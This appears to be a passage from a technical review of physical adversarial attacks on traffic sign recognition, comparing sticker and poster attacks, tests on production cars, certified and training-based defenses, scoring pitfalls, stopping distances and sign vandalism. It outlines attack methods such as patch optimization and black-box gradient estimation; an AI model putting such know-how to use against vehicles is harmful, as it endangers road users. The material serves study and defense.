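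The rooftop results have the same problem, because an attack counted as failed if the stop sign appeared on the dashboard at any point before the car passed it. The published results don't give how far away the car was when the sign appeared, so some of the patterns counted as failures on C1 and C2 may have delayed the display by many meters.

### What a test on a closed product can't settle

An outsider who tests a car sees only the final output of several processing steps. If C2 doesn't display a stop sign, the detector may have missed it, or it may have found the sign with a score too low for later software to accept. On public roads, a car may also combine the camera's result with speed limits stored in a map, so it could display the correct limit even if the camera missed the sign.

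Three rebuilt attacks, computed against two public models, mostly didn't transfer to the cars, but that doesn't mean the cars are robust. An attacker who could extract a car's network weights, or test many patterns on the same model of car, would be much more likely to succeed. The rebuilt patterns may also differ from the originals.

Leaving the cars unnamed protects their manufacturers but makes the main positive result hard to check. The group told C2's manufacturer about the attack, but another laboratory would have to identify the model before it could rent one and repeat the test. Even then, a software update may have changed the detector.

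It is also unclear how many cars the results represent. The study estimates that they represent at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The researchers got this figure by adding up all the sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of them. By the same sales figures, those four brands account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which of the five was not tested. The true share could be much smaller, because different models of one brand may not use the same camera or software.

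UC Irvine's release went further, describing the stickers as a danger to self-driving vehicles and mentioning Waymo's robotaxis. The group recorded what four consumer cars displayed to a driver at 5 mph. It did not test any robotaxis or measure whether the cars would have braked.

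## Defenses tested against sign patches

A defense can change how a sign recognition model is trained, or it can check and alter the images that pass through the model. Polarizing filters, proposed against reflective patches, instead filter the light that reaches the camera. A defense that works against stickers computed for an undefended model may still fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense and computes a new pattern to defeat it.

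### Training on rectangles

In adversarial training, a program attacks each training image and then adjusts the model's weights so that it labels the attacked image correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the model learns to resist. Ordinary adversarial training allows a small change to every pixel, whereas a sticker makes large changes to a few pixels. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, therefore trained a sign classifier against a single rectangle that could appear anywhere in the image with any content. Their training loop works like this:

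1. The program moves a gray rectangle of 7 by 7 pixels across the 32 by 32 crop, two pixels at a time, and keeps the position that raises the loss most.
2. It optimizes the pixels inside the rectangle with 30 steps of projected gradient descent.
3. It updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. It repeats this with the next images, computing each attack against the updated weights.

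The rectangle covers about 5% of the crop. A faster version uses the gradient to pick the ten most sensitive positions and tries only those.

Wu and colleagues tested classifiers with the LISA-CNN design on 40 stop signs from LISA. They digitally added stickers in the same places as Eykholt and colleagues had, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. The table gives the share of signs that each classifier labeled correctly. Randomized smoothing, a different defense, classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label.

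| Defense | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | Stop signs, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, fast search | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

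Training on rectangles gave more than twice the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training against the strongest attack. Accuracy on clean stop signs did not change, but the error rate on clean images of all signs rose from 1.3% to 7.5% with the full search. The paper's text gives clean accuracy of about 95% and attacked accuracy above 90%, but these figures come from different versions of the defense.

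The 90.5% is also the best result from eight settings of the full search, the worst of which gave 71%. The group apparently chose the best setting using the same 40 signs, so the figure would probably be lower on new signs.

This attack was partly adaptive because the attacker optimized the stickers' colors against the defended classifier. But the stickers had to stay in the positions used in the 2017 study. An attacker who could also move them to where this classifier is most vulnerable would be stronger.

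In another test, Wu and colleagues placed a square patch at random on many kinds of sign, and larger patches did more damage. The classifier trained with the fast search labeled 90.7% of the signs correctly when the patch covered 5% of the image, 72.3% at 20% and 58.7% at 25%. Without a defense, the rates were 75.9%, 33.1% and 22.5%. Training on small rectangles still helps against stickers as large as those of Zhao and colleagues, but much less reliably than against small ones.

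### Adversarial training of detectors on REAP

Hingun and colleagues applied adversarial training to the three detectors they had tested on REAP, their benchmark of patches rendered onto photographed signs. During training, they computed a separate patch for every sign and placed it at a random position. They ran only five steps of projected gradient descent per patch, but started from the patch computed in the previous round. The table shows the attack success rate on REAP-S before and after this training, averaged over its 11 sign classes. The rate again counts only signs that the detector recognized without a patch.

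| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 39.2% → 5.1% | 38.9% → 12.7% | 28.0% → 0.1% |
| 10 × 20 in | 56.1% → 23.5% | 52.8% → 34.7% | 38.4% → 0.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 82.0% → 53.6% | 86.1% → 64.3% | 83.5% → 4.3% |

The defense protects Faster R-CNN and YOLOF well against the smallest patch, but the largest patches still succeed more than half the time. For Faster R-CNN, the defense cut the smallest patch's success rate on stop signs and other octagonal signs from 27.7% to 2.0%.

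According to the paper's conclusion, adversarial training lowered mean average precision on clean images by about 5 points, but the results on the main version of REAP show no such loss. Mean average precision rose from 72.9 to 73.3 for Faster R-CNN, from 54.8 to 55.0 for YOLOF and from 68.2 to 74.2 for DINO. The only visible decline there was in YOLOF, which missed or mislabeled 21.0% of clean signs, up from 18.5%.

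After the training, DINO missed or mislabeled 9.4% of clean signs on the main benchmark but only 1.8% of signs with the smallest patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches. If it learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, it might mistake a patch on a wall for a sign, which the benchmark doesn't test.

The group tested adaptive attacks by computing all the patches in the table against the trained detectors' weights. They also optimized a new patch for each photograph, which no roadside attacker could do. This raised the success rate of the smallest patch to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, 28.2% on YOLOF and 2.7% on DINO. The group calls these rates an upper bound, but the optimization ran for only 100 steps instead of the usual 1,000, so a longer attack might do better. They describe their conclusion about robustness as tentative.

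### Finding and removing the patch

Patch removal leaves the recognition model unchanged and uses a separate program to look for a region that resembles an adversarial patch, then blank it out or repaint it before the model processes the image. Because signs are themselves small, high-contrast graphics, a program that removes suspicious regions aggressively may also damage genuine signs.

NAPGuard, one of the patch-finding defenses that Ma and colleagues tested against their text-to-image posters, avoided that damage, and the detector still found 97% of the genuine signs. But NAPGuard seemed the weakest of these defenses at stopping the posters. The group attributes this to the posters' natural look. If they are right, an attacker can get past such a filter with an ordinary-looking picture, without knowing how the filter works.

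SafeSign, a defense described in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), trains a neural network to restore the original image of a contaminated sign, using many possible contaminated patterns that a second network generates. The paper reports that this improved average recognition accuracy by up to 54.8% against attacks using infrared light, lasers, shadows and projectors. These were existing attacks that use light, so the figure doesn't apply to printed stickers or to patterns designed to survive the restoration.

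### Masks that guarantee a label

A certified defense comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch within stated limits can change the output. The proof covers any pattern on the patch, including one computed by an adaptive attacker.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested one such defense, PatchCleanser, on GTSRB in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They assume one square patch that covers at most 2.4% of the image, or 5 by 5 pixels in a 32 by 32 crop. On a 76 cm stop sign that fills the crop, such a patch would be about 12 cm wide.

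The defense uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, spaced so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The classifier labels the image once with each mask applied. If all the labels agree, the defense outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one and adds each of the other masks to it in turn. It outputs the minority label if that label never changes, and the most common label otherwise.

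If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the defense also labels the attacked image correctly. Let A be a mask that covers the whole patch. With A in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under A, so its label is correct and stays correct when any second mask is added. If another mask, B, leaves part of the patch visible and the classifier gives a wrong label, adding A hides the patch and restores the correct label. A wrong label therefore never holds under every second mask. If most single masks give the wrong label, A is in the minority, and the defense outputs A's label because it holds under every second mask. If most give the correct label, the defense keeps it because no minority label does.

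The defense certifies an image only if the network labels it correctly under all 666 mask combinations (630 pairs and 36 single masks). This is hard with signs because a mask over the center can hide the digits of a speed limit. With a normally trained ResNet-50, the defense certified only 4.8% of the test images. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images with random pairs of masks, which raised the rate to 60.0%. With the defense running, this network labeled 93.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 99.2% for a normal network without a defense.

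The group also attacked the images with actual patches, and the defended network labeled 85.7% of the images correctly. These patches were computed against the network without its masks, so they were not adaptive. A better attacker could lower accuracy further, but not below 60.0% on these images if the patch stays within the limits. All the patches were digital, and each result comes from a single training run and 2,000 test images.

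### Guarantees for detectors

PatchCleanser protects only classifiers. *DetectorGuard*, by Xiang and Mittal (2021), runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model that estimates where in the image there is an object of any kind. Each output of the second model depends on a small window of the image, so a small patch can affect only a few outputs. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the windows are $r$ pixels wide and neighboring windows are $s$ pixels apart, the patch affects at most

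$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

outputs in each direction. For a patch of 32 pixels and windows of 33 pixels spaced 8 apart, that is 8 outputs. If the second model finds an object where the detector reports nothing, the system raises an alert. The guarantee is that the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert.

A car would still need a way to respond to an alert, and some alerts would be false. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reported false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 2.4% would mean about 43 false alerts a minute.

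The ObjectSeeker defense raises no alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and makes two masked copies for each line, one with each side blanked out, for a total of 120. If a sticker covers the left third of a stop sign and a vertical line passes just to the right of it, one masked copy shows the other two thirds of the sign and none of the sticker. If the detector finds the sign in that copy, nothing the attacker prints on the sticker can change that result. The defense requires no information about the sticker's size, shape or position.

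ObjectSeeker then has to merge the boxes from all these images without letting the attacker delete the good ones. It drops a box found in a masked image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box with the same label from the full image. The attacker may control the box in the full image, but this doesn't help much. Suppose the masked image yields a box that covers exactly half the sign. To have it dropped, the attacker must produce a "stop sign" box that covers more than 60% of that half, or more than 30% of the sign, and the detector then reports a stop sign there anyway. In general, ObjectSeeker guarantees that it will detect more than a share $T$ of the object if

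$$\frac{0.6\,|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b|}{|b|}>T,$$

where $b$ is the true box, $b_m$ is the box from the masked image, bars denote area and $b_m\setminus b$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the true box.

The table gives the certified recall, which is the share of all objects in the test images that have this guarantee. The attacker may put one square patch, covering 1% of the image, anywhere on the object. VOC, like COCO, is a general collection of photographs. YOLOR and Swin are the detectors being defended.

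| Images and detector | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any label | ObjectSeeker, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 12.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 10.4% | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 3.0% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 2.4% | 14.2% | 11.7% |

When the patch was far from the object, ObjectSeeker's certified recall with the correct label was much higher, from 34.9% to 68.0%. The lower rates for closer patches matter more for signs because the attacker puts the stickers on the sign itself. Average precision on clean images fell by only about one point, but the detector has to process 120 extra images per frame. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics processors and further optimization raised the speed to 25 frames per second.

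Neither set of results gives a rate for traffic signs, because VOC contains none and the COCO figures are averages over 80 kinds of object. Signs are also small in the image. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is 96 pixels wide. With the camera from the earlier examples, a stop sign appears that wide at about 8 m. At greater distances, a patch of the permitted size could cover the whole sign, and there would be no guarantee. Real stickers shrink in the image along with the sign, so certifying against smaller patches would give higher rates, but these tests don't show how much higher.

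The assumption of a single patch is a more serious problem. Eykholt and colleagues hid stop signs with one sticker above the word STOP and another below it. No single line separates both stickers from most of the sign. Xiang and colleagues extended their defense to two patches by combining masks in pairs. A pair could cover the top and bottom of the sign and leave the word visible. Certified recall for patches on the object was 5.1% in a trial on 200 VOC images, with each patch covering 0.5% of the image. With 30 lines in each direction, the two-patch defense could require more than 7,000 masked images per frame.

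Both detector defenses address only hiding attacks. ObjectSeeker may make appearing attacks easier, because it can report a false sign that the detector finds in just one masked image. Storing a sign after a single detection has the same drawback. For mislabeled signs, Xiang and Mittal suggest passing the detected box to a robust classifier, such as one protected by masks. However, the main tests of ObjectSeeker use $T=0$, so the guaranteed box may contain only a sliver of the sign, too little for a classifier to label.

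### Patterns that cover the whole sign

Masking defenses need part of the sign to remain visible once the patch is hidden. A poster attack leaves no part visible, because any mask that covers the poster also covers the whole sign. Xiang and colleagues exclude this case because, they argue, nobody can recognize a completely hidden object. But the RP2 poster still looked like a stop sign to people, unlike a blank sheet. The proofs must hold for anything the attacker prints inside the patch, so they can't rely on the poster changing the original sign only a little.

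Training on small patches doesn't protect a detector against posters either. Hingun and colleagues tested their adversarially trained detectors on REAP-S with a pattern that covered the entire sign. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of signs against Faster R-CNN and 99.1% against YOLOF. The rate against DINO was lower, at 66.2%, probably because the classes in REAP-S are based on shape and DINO could still use the sign's outline. On the main benchmark, where many signs share a shape, the rate against DINO was 78%.

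Ordinary adversarial training suits faint posters better because it trains the classifier on images with small changes everywhere. Wu and colleagues changed every pixel of their sign images by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. A classifier trained this way still labeled 86.8% of the images correctly, while a normal one managed 24.7%. At 16 levels, the trained classifier's accuracy fell to 54.0%. ShapeShifter changed the red area of its stop signs far more than that, so a car would need protection against large changes over a large area. None of these defenses provides that reliably.

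### Comparing frames

Checks across video frames look for changes in the model's output that normal driving wouldn't cause, regardless of how much of the sign a pattern covers. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, which compares a detector's raw output for the current frame with its output for a nearby earlier frame. For frames half a second apart, the mean squared difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) when both were clean and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when one contained a patch. If both sets of differences follow a bell curve, a threshold of 36 would catch about 99% of the patched pairs and flag about 5% of the clean ones. ADAV then searches the flagged frames for a patch and masks it.

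This defense works best when a patch suddenly makes several objects disappear. A sticker that hides only its own sign may cause no sudden change, because the detector never reported the sign. The sign also appears tiny when it first comes into view, so the sticker's effect on the output can grow gradually. An adaptive attacker could optimize the sticker for this gradual effect.

*Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) tests an attack detector on sequences of clean and altered traffic signs, including stop signs. The altered signs carry a patch optimized over many views to fool a ResNet-50 classifier. An adaptive attacker would also have to fool the attack detector, which is harder, but the same kind of optimization can address it.

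Comparing frames can reveal an adversarial pattern only if the pattern's effect varies between frames. Patterns optimized with expectation over transformation (EOT) should cause the same error from every view, and the 2017 rectangles nearly did in the drive-by test.

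## How the tests compare: distance, angle, speed and scoring

The table puts the main physical tests of sign attacks into common units. The attacks' success rates range from 6.67% to 100%, but much of that spread comes from how each group ran and scored its test. A dash marks an attack that makes the model detect a sign where there is none, so there is no clean sign to compare.

| Test | Model | Print | Distance and angle | Speed and camera | What the group counted | Clean sign | Headline rate |
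|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017, stationary | LISA-CNN | Stickers on a 76 cm stop sign | 1.5–12 m, 0–60° | Standing still | 15 photographs, cropped by hand | Same positions | 100% targeted |
| The same stickers, drive-by | LISA-CNN | As above | From 76 m | Up to 20 mph, phone | Every tenth frame of two videos, cropped by hand | Separate videos | 84.8% targeted |
| Chen and colleagues, "person" | Faster R-CNN | Stop sign poster | From 61 m | 5–15 mph, phone | All 405 frames of one video | In the same frames | 47% targeted |
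| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018, outdoors | YOLO v2 | Stickers on about 25% of a stop sign | From 9 m | Walking pace | 230 frames | None reported | 63.5% hidden |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, blank panels | Classifier for German signs | 76 cm panel | From 25 m | 10 mph | Every fifth frame, if the software located the panel | – | 96.5% targeted |
| Zhao and colleagues, hiding | YOLO v3 | Stickers on 20–25% of a stop sign | From 25 m | 19 mph, phone | All frames | In a separate test | 60–72% hidden |
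| Zhao and colleagues, appearing | YOLO v3 | 60 cm poster | From 25 m | 19 mph, phone | All frames | – | 76–78% |
| Jia and colleagues, hiding | YOLOv5 | Whole speed limit sign | From 30 m | 12–19 mph | 824 frames | Yes | 96.5% hidden |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 stickers | YOLO v2 | Full-size stop sign | 45 to 4 m, from the lane | Phone | At least 400 frames in each of nine distance ranges | Same ranges | 71.2% hidden |
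| *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* | Four production cars | Full-size stop and speed limit signs | From 50 m | 5 mph, the car's camera | 90 runs, judged by the dashboard | Yes | 6.67% hidden |

The attackers knew the weights of every model in the table except those in the production cars. Seven of the ten tests involve only stop signs, and no car went faster than 20 mph. The groups seem to have made very few copies of each pattern, so one unusually good or bad print could affect a whole result.

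The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues marks 15 of 19 sign attacks as tested in the real world, but notes that only a few went beyond stationary tests. It also finds that most groups reused the same models and settings. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues likewise object in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* that nobody had tested sticker attacks on several network designs in a standard setup. The 2024 comparison of eight classifiers is an exception.

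*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), the follow-up to *DARTS* by Morgulis and colleagues, is another exception to the usual pattern. They attacked speed limit signs without access to the car's model and claim to have fooled a commercial car consistently in real driving. The rate in the last row of the table is low by contrast, but the two studies used different attacks and cars.

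### Choices that change the rate

Changing one part of a test, or only the way of scoring it, can move the rate by 27 to 53 percentage points.

| What changes | Attack | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hand crops or random crops | 2017 rectangles on LISA-CNN | 100% or 70% |
| Target label or any error | ShapeShifter, "sports ball" | 40% or 93% |
| Threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 | ShapeShifter, "person" | 87% or 60% |
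| Indoors or outdoors | Zhao's hiding stickers on YOLO v3 | 92.4% or 53% |

Two attacks whose published rates differ by 20 points could therefore be equally strong. Reporting the detector's scores would at least remove the dependence on the threshold. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which concerns person detectors, argues that success rates over video frames don't permit a fair comparison of patches. It instead averages the highest detection score in each frame for each patch. The tests took place in a laboratory with controlled light, with cardboard figures as targets and the patches displayed on a screen. Using a screen makes the comparison more even but leaves out printing errors, which a sign attack has to survive.

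### The distance at which a car must see the sign

To obey a stop sign, a car has to detect it while there is still room to stop. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Assume a delay of 0.5 s and gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², the lower of the two rates in the 2023 simulation. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car travels 6.7 m before it brakes and about 26.5 m while braking, for a total of 33 m (109 ft). Harder braking shortens the distance:

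| Speed | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 16 m | 11 m |
| 25 mph | 24 m | 16 m |
| 30 mph | 33 m | 22 m |
| 35 mph | 44 m | 28 m |

The stationary grid that Eykholt and Chen used ends at 40 ft (12 m). A car braking gently can stop within that distance only if it is going about 17 mph or slower, so success at all 15 positions is weak evidence that a car at 30 mph would run the sign. Recordings that start at 25 or 30 m also begin too late for gentle braking at 30 mph, and only their first 3 to 8 m are early enough for hard braking.

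Zhao and colleagues did consider stopping distance. They cite an Australian government table that gives a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h (37 mph) on a dry road, which implies a deceleration of almost 7 m/s². They add that a car that recognizes a stop sign only at 10 m may be unable to stop in time.

An attack that hides a stop sign only has to work beyond the car's stopping distance, but one that makes a false sign appear can still cause sudden braking at close range.

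### Why a percentage of frames can mislead

At a steady speed, every meter of the approach supplies the same number of frames, whether or not the car can still stop. The rate therefore depends on where the recording starts. Take the detection rates that Wang and colleagues measured for the 2018 stickers on YOLO v2, and weight each distance range by its length:

| Recording starts at | Sign with stickers missed | Clean sign missed |
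|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 74% | 73% |
| 25 m | 49% | 47% |
| 15 m | 19% | 13% |

The stickers and the detector are the same in every row. Starting farther away makes the attack look much stronger because YOLO v2 can't find even a clean sign beyond 20 m. (The published 71.2% is a plain average of the nine ranges, so the single meter from 4 to 5 m counts as much as each 5 m range.)

Frames are also not independent trials. Zhao and colleagues reported both the overall success rate and the best rate in any 100 consecutive frames recorded from beyond 10 m. One of their stickers hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 53% of 963 outdoor frames, but in at least 93% of its best 100-frame window. If frames were independent, the success rate in nearly all such windows would fall between about 43% and 63%, so the successes must have come in long stretches.

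They chose 100 frames because this is 3.3 seconds of video, which they considered a good indicator of whether the attack could cause a wrong decision. But the camera took 963 frames to cover about 24 m, so at a steady pace 100 frames cover only 2.5 m, which a car at 30 mph drives in less than 0.2 seconds.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information such frames contain. Suppose there are $k$ runs of $m$ frames each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the results comes from differences between runs. The frames are then worth about

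$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With two runs of 200 frames and $\rho=0.2$, the 400 frames are worth about 10. Recording ten times as many frames in each run still gives about 10, whereas ten runs of 200 frames give 49. The value of 0.2 is only an example, and nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a single run.

Repeated trials are practical, at least on a small scale. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 independent trials for each combination of distance and angle, with printed patches 24 cm wide. Even if all 20 trials succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, but a single video can't support any such estimate.

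### Studies that vary the conditions

Woitschek and Schneider (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, varied only the attacker's access to the model. They altered a stop sign so that a classifier trained on GTSRB would label it "speed limit 60". They tested each pattern in 1,000 random views with changes in rotation, perspective, color, scale and background noise. Despite the title, all of these views were digital. The table gives the share of views that the classifier labeled "speed limit 60".

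| What the attacker has | Unrestricted pattern | Less visible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 98.2% | 76.4% |
| Probability of every label | 92.7% | 65.6% |
| Final label only, estimating the gradient | 90.6% | 61.2% |
| Final label only, training a copy with the same design | 95.8% | 70.6% |
| Final label only, training a copy with another design on unrelated photographs | 94.8% | 56.3% |
| Black rectangles placed by hand | – | 46.9% |

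The program estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image, subtracting the same noise from the original image, and comparing the two losses. If the model returns only the final label, the program has to estimate each loss from 50 more noisy copies. By the paper's formulas, a single step with 2,000 noise patterns then takes 200,000 classifications. An attacker could hardly do this with a car, so training a copy of the model is more realistic, although it also requires querying the original.

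The test favored the attacker because it used the same kinds of random views as the optimization. The results are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the model's weights under these conditions, but they don't show how cameras, weather, speed or printing would affect the attack.

The hand-placed rectangles worked almost as well as the less visible pattern computed with the weights. The classifier still labeled the sign "Stop" in 18.9% of views with the rectangles and 18.1% with the pattern. But Woitschek and Schneider had placed the rectangles where the computed patterns were strongest.

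Of the other sign studies, Zhao's tests the widest range of physical conditions, covering distance, angle, sun and cloud, indoor and outdoor scenes, and two speeds. Zimmer and colleagues also moved the camera half a meter to either side to imitate different positions in the lane, and set up a second camera with a different sensor. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compares physical and digital patches on general objects while changing rotation, patch size, brightness and hue. The digital patch worked at every brightness. The physical one stopped working once the image became so bright that pixels reached their maximum value, a failure that a simulation can miss if it only brightens the patch.

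In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to combine real scenes with controlled changes of view. They reconstruct a scene in 3D from photographs, attach a fixed patch to an object in it, and render the result from many positions. This maps the distances and angles at which the attack works, which they call its operational envelope. In seven real scenes, the success rates showed 99.30% agreement with those from physical photographs, compared with 93.54% for a method that pastes a transformed patch onto a flat image.

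Even the simpler method, pasting, scores 93.54% overall, but it makes a serious error in close views from the side, where it could predict a high success rate for a physical patch that almost never worked. AdvScene avoids this error, but it covers mostly static scenes and doesn't try to simulate every physical condition.

Print quality is harder to compare, since Chen's group, for example, used its two printers for different patterns. Printing alone can also affect detection. In the drive-by test of July 2017, Lu and colleagues found that YOLO first detected a real stop sign from farther away than their printed ones, whether clean or perturbed. Comparing a perturbed print with a real sign would therefore attribute some of the printer's effect to the attack. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage, describes a better comparison between clean and altered speed limit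 signs from the same printer.

### What a comparable protocol would record

For a hiding attack, the most useful result of each run is the distance at which the system first accepts the real sign. Anyone can compare that distance with the stopping distance for a given speed and braking rate. Slow drives would then be informative about faster traffic too, apart from motion blur and the smaller number of frames. To make this possible, researchers would need to record:

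- **The print:** its size, the share of the sign it covers, the printer and material, and the results for several copies.
- **The camera:** its resolution, field of view and exposure, its height, and its sideways distance from the sign.
- **Every frame:** the distance to the sign, its width in pixels, and the model's scores for the correct and target labels, including frames in which the model found nothing.
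- **The whole approach:** results by distance, starting beyond both the stopping distance and the farthest point at which the model finds a clean sign.
- **Three controls:** a real clean sign, a clean print from the same printer, and an unoptimized pattern with the same size and colors.
- **Repeated runs:** at least 20 for a main result, spread over several days and prints, with a separate result for each run.
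- **The scoring rules:** the confidence threshold, the cropping method, any frames left out, and whether any wrong label counts as a success.
- **The attacker's access:** the weights, scores or labels used to compute the pattern, and the number of patterns tried before choosing the one to print.

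## Whether adversarial signs add risk beyond ordinary vandalism

An attacker who can put stickers on a stop sign can also knock it over. For this reason, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the adversarial stop sign is a poor example of a security threat.

Some critics argue that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction has no reason to keep the change small or leave the sign legible. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Computing an adversarial pattern takes expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the car's model. Knocking the sign down works against every model, from any angle and in any light, and vandals already do it.

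Gilmer and colleagues add that self-driving cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. Some pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A car that handles all this safely should also handle a stop sign that its detector misses because of stickers.

Their main target was research on defenses against very small changes, and they note that the RP2 stickers are far from subtle. They doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but gets more ordinary signs wrong. The same trade-off arises with defenses against stickers. The faster version of the rectangle training by Wu and colleagues mislabeled 2.9 more clean signs in every 100, but correctly labeled 59 more attacked ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it reduces the total only when more than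 about 5% of the signs a car meets carry adversarial stickers. (This is a rough estimate, since the clean figure covers all signs and the attacked figure only stop signs.)

Ismail (2026) raises similar objections in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, a news article about signs with written commands. Ismail writes that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake, but cites no test of this. Braking for cross traffic works only if the sensors have a clear view early enough. It would help equally if someone had stolen the sign, so it doesn't show that stickers are less dangerous than theft.

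### How common sign vandalism is

The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Countermeasures for Sign Vandalism* (1986) estimates that vandalism forces American road agencies to replace one sign in ten each year. Theft accounts for over a third of cases, and vandals deface stop signs more often than any other sign. The manual also lists unauthorized stickers as a type of damage, with political ones common in election years.

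According to the manual, some of its figures lack statistical support. Its estimates of the annual cost range from $50 million to $2 billion. One estimate of nearly $1 billion is based on the assumption that agencies spend 30% of their highway maintenance budgets on signs, although 60% of the state agencies surveyed put that share below 20%.

The one-in-ten figure reappears in *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), a leaflet from InTrans, a transportation institute at Iowa State University. It cites an Iowa study in which broken or knocked-down signs were the most common type of vandalism, followed by stolen signs. Gunshots accounted for about 11% of the vandalized signs.

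A field study in North Carolina found much less damage. Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues (2006) accompanied crews on nighttime inspections for *Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety*. They estimated that people irreparably damage 1.3% of signs a year, and that the state replaces another 2.4% outside these inspections because of vandalism. The total of about 3.7% is well under half the older estimate. This study is better evidence because the group collected field and cost data, but it covers only one state.

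Few records exist of deaths from vandalized or stolen signs. Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) reports an average of two such deaths a year in seven states that keep records of them. The article doesn't make clear whether this figure is for all seven states combined or for each state.

### The Florida stop sign

Shortly before midnight on February 7, 1996, a truck hit a car at a rural junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and killed the three 18-year-olds in the car. Investigators found the junction's stop sign lying on the ground. Three young people admitted stealing about 20 other signs in the area but denied touching this one. In 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

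Judge Davis (2001), writing for the appeal court in *Miller v. State*, reversed the manslaughter convictions because the prosecutor's closing argument had made the trial unfair. The prosecutor had twice told the jury that a witness was "relatively certain" the defendants took the signs the night before the crash, but the witness had said, "I believe they said the day before." The prosecutor had also presented a deputy's remarks about body language as if they were expert testimony. A companion opinion, *Baillie v. State* (2001), reversed a co-defendant's convictions for the same reason.

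Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges against all three on May 21, 2001, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. The theft convictions led to community service. Go! Magazine cited the manslaughter convictions in 2014 without mentioning the reversal.

It is unclear who or what brought the sign down. One driver testified that he saw a truck backing toward the sign the day before the crash, and that the sign was on the ground when he returned after lunch. The case is good evidence that a missing stop sign can contribute to deaths, but not that vandals caused these deaths.

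The physical tests of adversarial signs described in earlier sections were all researchers' own experiments, and none documents a crash on a public road. Such a crash could still have happened. An investigator who found stickers on a sign would need the car's recordings or software to establish whether the stickers had caused the car's error.

### How long an altered sign stays up

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone detects it. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many vehicles the pattern fools. Suppose a share $p$ of passing vehicles would miss the altered sign. If it stays up for $T_a$ days and a knocked-down sign stays down for $T_r$ days, the altered sign affects more vehicles only if

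$$p\,T_a>T_r .$$

If the pattern fools 2% of vehicles, an altered sign affects more vehicles than a removed one only if it stays up more than 50 times as long as the removed sign is missing. A sign left on the ground for two days would affect as many vehicles as stickers left up for 100 days. This comparison exaggerates the effect of removing a sign, because drivers who know the junction may stop anyway.

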